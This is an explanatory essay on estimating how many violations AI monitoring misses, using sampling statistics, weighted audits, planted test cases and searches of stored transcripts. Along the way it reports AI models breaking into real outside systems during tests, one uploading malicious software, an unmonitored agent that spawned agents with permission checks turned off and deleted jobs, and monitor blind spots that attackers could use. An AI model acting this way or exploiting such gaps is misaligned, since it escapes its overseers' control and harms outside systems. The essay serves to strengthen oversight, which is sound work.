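Retraining on the reviewers' verdicts doesn't solve this. The classifier gets better on the kinds of output it already flags, but it gets no examples of the violations it clears. Its precision can rise for months while its misses stay the same. The operator can find those misses only by checking cleared outputs or sending known violations through the process.

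### What a clean random sample proves

The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of cleared outputs. If a share *r* of the cleared outputs are violations, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An operator that finds no violations in the sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

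The classifier in the running example clears about 9.89 million outputs a day, including 1,000 violations. A random sample of 3,000 would contain no violations about three times out of four. The rule of three would then put the violation rate below 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, which allows for about 9,900 misses a day, almost ten times the true number. Reading the sample would take 31 reviewers a day.

A larger sample lowers the limit but is more likely to contain a violation. To show that there are fewer than 2,000 misses a day, the operator would need a sample of about 14,800 outputs with no violations. With 1,000 real misses a day, that would happen only 22% of the time. The limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n* if the sample contains one violation, and to 6.3/*n* if it contains two.

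The operator could also read 3,000 outputs every day for a month. The 90,000 outputs would contain about nine violations, which would give an estimate of 1,000 misses a day with a typical error of about 330. This would cost $225,000 and would work only if the rate of misses stayed roughly constant during the month.

The rule assumes that readers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise 80%, the limit becomes 3 / (0.8 × *n*), and a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 12,400 misses. If they recognise only half, as in the earlier example of violations designed to look harmless, the figure rises to about 19,800. Specialists would also have to check the readers' false alarms, about 150 in a sample of 3,000.

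Reading a random sample reveals little about the rarest violations. If ten outputs a day help somebody build a weapon and the classifier misses one, finding no violations in a sample of a million outputs still wouldn't rule out about 30 misses a day.

### Reading more of the high scores

The operator can sample only the cleared outputs, using the uneven sampling described earlier for base rates, and read more of those that scored just below the threshold. In the invented figures below, the operator labels 1,000 outputs from each group.

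| Score | Cleared outputs | Misses | Misses expected in 1,000 labels | Outputs each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 600 | 6 | 100 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 900 |
| Lowest | 8,891,100 | 100 | 0.01 | 8,891 |

Six violations just below the threshold count as 600 in the estimate. With the same 3,000 labels, this weighted audit should find about six misses, while a plain random sample would find 0.3. The typical error in the estimate falls from about 1,800 to about 1,100. The six examples also show the operator what its classifier gets wrong. If four of them are the same kind of investment scam, the operator can retrain the classifier on that scam.

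The weighted audit is weakest in the lowest group. If a sample of 1,000 from that group contains no violations, the upper limit on its misses is still 3 in 1,000, or about 26,700 a day. The plain sample of 3,000 gave a limit of 9,900 for all groups together, so the weighted audit finds more violations but gives a weaker guarantee. A single violation found in the lowest group would also add 8,891 to the estimate.

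This matters most for outputs designed to escape detection by scoring low. In the earlier example, 5,400 random reviews a day found one only about every 18 days. The operator would do better to choose which outputs to review using a signal that is harder for their authors to influence, such as the account's history or a different model's score.

### Traffic that no sample can reach

Anthropic monitors its own staff's AI agents by sampling their traffic at very uneven rates. An appendix to its August 2026 risk report describes this monitoring, and the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes much of the appendix in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic runs one monitoring model on 25% of the prompts and completions in which a common coding agent might take an impactful action, on 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and, though not consistently, on about 0.02% of all traffic. These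 rates depend on the type of traffic rather than on a score, but the same weighting applies, so an incident found in traffic sampled at 0.2% represents about 500 similar incidents.

A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the cyber incidents behind the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a run with 500 suspicious steps has a 63% chance of having at least one of them read if the system samples single steps at random, but a 0.2% chance if it samples whole runs.

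No weighting can correct for traffic that could never be selected for review. The same commentary describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored and with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

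*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes having outside evaluators check such systems, lists several causes of gaps. A company may exempt some traffic, its sorting rules may send risky activity to a weaker monitor, or its records may be incomplete. High coverage in one category can also hide gaps in another. OpenAI has reported that monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic in one category. For the imaginary operator, though, 0.1% would be 10,000 outputs a day, and an agent or user who knew how to get into that 0.1% could keep all of their activity unmonitored.

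Anthropic excludes steps that involve no tool calls, since an agent can't directly do damage in them. thezvi objects that no area should be completely safe from inspection, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of being read, however harmless it looks. That seems right. Such a sample would rarely catch anything, but it would give every kind of traffic a known chance of selection, which the rule of three requires.

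### The contractor conversations

A company that discovers a gap in its screening can search its stored transcripts for what it missed. Anthropic had to do this after the eleven-month failure described earlier, which affected the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors generated about 133 million exchanges there without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

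Anthropic prompted one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to flag harmful biological content and ran it over every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, according to The Next Web. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to get harmful answers to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

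A search that finds no cases proves more when the scanner's recall is higher. If the scanner catches a share *R* of real cases, the chance that it misses all *m* cases is (1 − *R*)ᵐ. The table shows the largest number of real cases that would still leave at least a 5% chance of finding none.

| Scanner's recall | Real cases that could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
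| 5% | 58 |

Even a poor scanner sets a much tighter limit on the possible number of bad exchanges than random reading does. If staff had read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing, there could still have been 133,000 bad ones. The scanner search is therefore good evidence that contractors weren't openly asking for help with biological weapons in large numbers.

The table assumes that the scanner is equally likely to catch every case. If it can't recognise a certain kind of request, its recall for that kind is zero, and the search puts no upper limit on how many such requests there were. The scanner also checked only what people asked, not what the model answered, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that got a dangerous reply.

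The 30 random transcripts came from conversations the scanner had already flagged, so they don't help with this. They test whether the "red-teaming" label was a good enough reason to set 378 transcripts aside. Even if all 30 were harmless, the rule of three allows up to about 10% of the 378, or nearly 40, to be something worse. This uncertainty is worrying because Anthropic's report acknowledges that one of the company's vendors could probably have hired a would-be attacker as a red-teamer. Reading all 378 at five minutes each would have taken one person about four days, although long transcripts would take more time.

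The red-teaming conversations could also have helped measure the scanner's recall. Anthropic presumably knows which contractors it asked to seek harmful biological content, so it could count how many of their conversations the scanner flagged.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short and making a weapon would take sustained help. This argument is useful because it doesn't depend on how well the scanner worked. But Anthropic also concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

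A check requiring much less work could have exposed the gap early. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day. In Anthropic's later trial of its classifiers on ordinary traffic, the system flagged 0.05%. At that rate, the contractors' exchanges would have produced about 200 flags a day. An alert set to go off when any large source of traffic produces no flags would have done so on the first day.

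### The search of 481 million transcripts

In its other large search, Anthropic looked for unauthorised internet access by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

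To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed some. Anthropic noticed in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. A more accurate scanner wouldn't have helped, because the scan never covered those transcripts.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

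This is strong evidence against the specific mistake in the earlier search, since such a broad search is unlikely to miss much. It is weaker evidence about recall, because a scanner that catches 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out only a recall below about 47%. At that recall, up to four more incidents could have gone unnoticed.

The real uncertainty is larger, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. An incident of a different kind might be harder to find. For example, if a model reached the internet without leaving an address in the transcript, the initial scan could have dropped that transcript before Claude saw it.

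Claude could also misjudge what it read. Anthropic separately tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's reasoning had led them to conclude that it was using a simulated internet. People could not have checked all 9.2 million transcripts instead, because that would take about 767,000 hours at five minutes each.

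The absence of other severe incidents also doesn't mean nothing else went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that monitors found misconfigurations in the company's test environments that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside them. It also says that, before the incidents, the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the fact.

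A separate search by another team can help estimate how many incidents both searches missed. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents and another finds 15, and 12 appear in both sets. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, so its recall is about 80%, and its 20 incidents imply a total of about 25. The teams found 23 between them, so both missed about two. METR is now investigating the four incidents with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred, so it could provide such a comparison. But if both teams use similar models and look for similar signs, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the estimate of how many they missed will be too low.

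### Planted test cases

An operator can measure recall directly by planting a known number of realistic violations, written or generated by staff, in ordinary traffic and counting how many the whole process catches. Unlike the hidden test items described earlier, which go straight into the review queue and test only the reviewers, violations planted in raw traffic also test the monitoring, the classifier and every filter in between.

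Suppose an operator plants 200 cases:

| Stage | Cases left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | |
| Monitoring covers them | 190 | 95% |
| Classifier flags them | 171 | 90% |
| They survive the filters and reach a person | 103 | 60% |
| Reviewer escalates them | 82 | 80% |

The whole process catches 41% of the cases, give or take about seven percentage points. An operator that tested only its classifier would report 90%. In the table, the filters miss 68 cases and the classifier misses 19, so money is better spent on improving the filters.

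Losing correct flags before human review is a problem. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of internal AI agents a week and that people read about 50. According to thezvi, the filters between the monitors and the reviewers cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests they also discarded most of the correct flags. A persistent attacker would still get caught eventually if the filters discarded cases at random, but if they always discarded the same kind of case, reviewers would never see an attack of that kind.

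Reviewers can also miss real problems. Anthropic found that people had dismissed some correct flags on flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

Planted cases let an operator estimate how many real violations it misses. If the process confirms 410 real violations a week and catches 41% of planted ones, there are probably about 1,000 in total. But this works only if the planted cases are as hard to catch as the real ones. If the process catches only 20% of real violations, the total is about 2,050. Staff who know how the classifier works may write cases that resemble its training data, which would make them too easy to catch.

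People who try to defeat the system can supply harder cases. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This offers limited reassurance, because it means the worst known weaknesses were still there. Some of the new weaknesses have since been fixed.

If an operator plants 60 cases and all of them reach a human reviewer, then by the rule of three, the process could still be losing up to 5% of such cases. To lower that limit to 1%, the operator needs about 300 cases for each kind of violation it cares about.

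Unlike reading cleared outputs, planting cases can test for violations too rare to find in a random sample, and it doesn't require anyone to read innocent users' conversations. It can also check every route into the system. One obviously dangerous question sent through the contractor platform in May 2025 should have shown that nothing there was blocking or recording it. The operator has to keep a private list of the planted cases so that it can remove them from its statistics and prevent reviewers from reporting invented users to the police.

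### What companies could publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from a 2026 fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues that outsiders can't currently judge how well such monitoring works. It found published information only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of these attacks reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

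GovAI proposes that companies publish four figures:

- the share of outputs they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It adds that the synthetic attacks have to resemble real ones, since the second and third figures would otherwise mean little.

Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough estimate of recall for the whole process, provided the company planted the attacks only in monitored traffic. Coverage needs a separate figure for each type of use because an average can hide a gap like the one on the contractor platform.

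The delay matters because a process can catch a violation too late to prevent any harm. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a weekly review couldn't have stopped them. The January incident took about seven months to find. An average would hide a case like that, so companies should publish their longest delays along with the average.

GovAI's proposals cover AI agents working inside the companies that build them, but the same figures would be just as useful for monitoring misuse by users. The main objection to publishing them is that they could help an attacker choose the least monitored route. A company could avoid this by giving the detailed breakdown to an outside assessor and publishing only the totals.

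### A checklist for an outside assessor

1. Compare the number of outputs the model produced with the number that monitoring recorded, for each source of traffic. Find out who can turn monitoring off, and whether an AI agent can.
2. Look for any large source that produces no flags.
3. Ask how many cleared outputs people have read at random and how many violations they found. If they found none, divide three by the number they read, then multiply by the number of cleared outputs.
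4. If the operator reads more of the high scores, ask for the result in the lowest-scoring group separately.
5. Plant test cases that the operator's staff didn't write, through every route, and count how many reach a person and how many the reviewer escalates.
6. For any search of old transcripts, ask which transcripts it left out, how the scanner did on known cases that its designers hadn't seen, and whether anybody read what it didn't flag.
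7. Ask for the longest delays between an output and a reviewer's decision, as well as the average.
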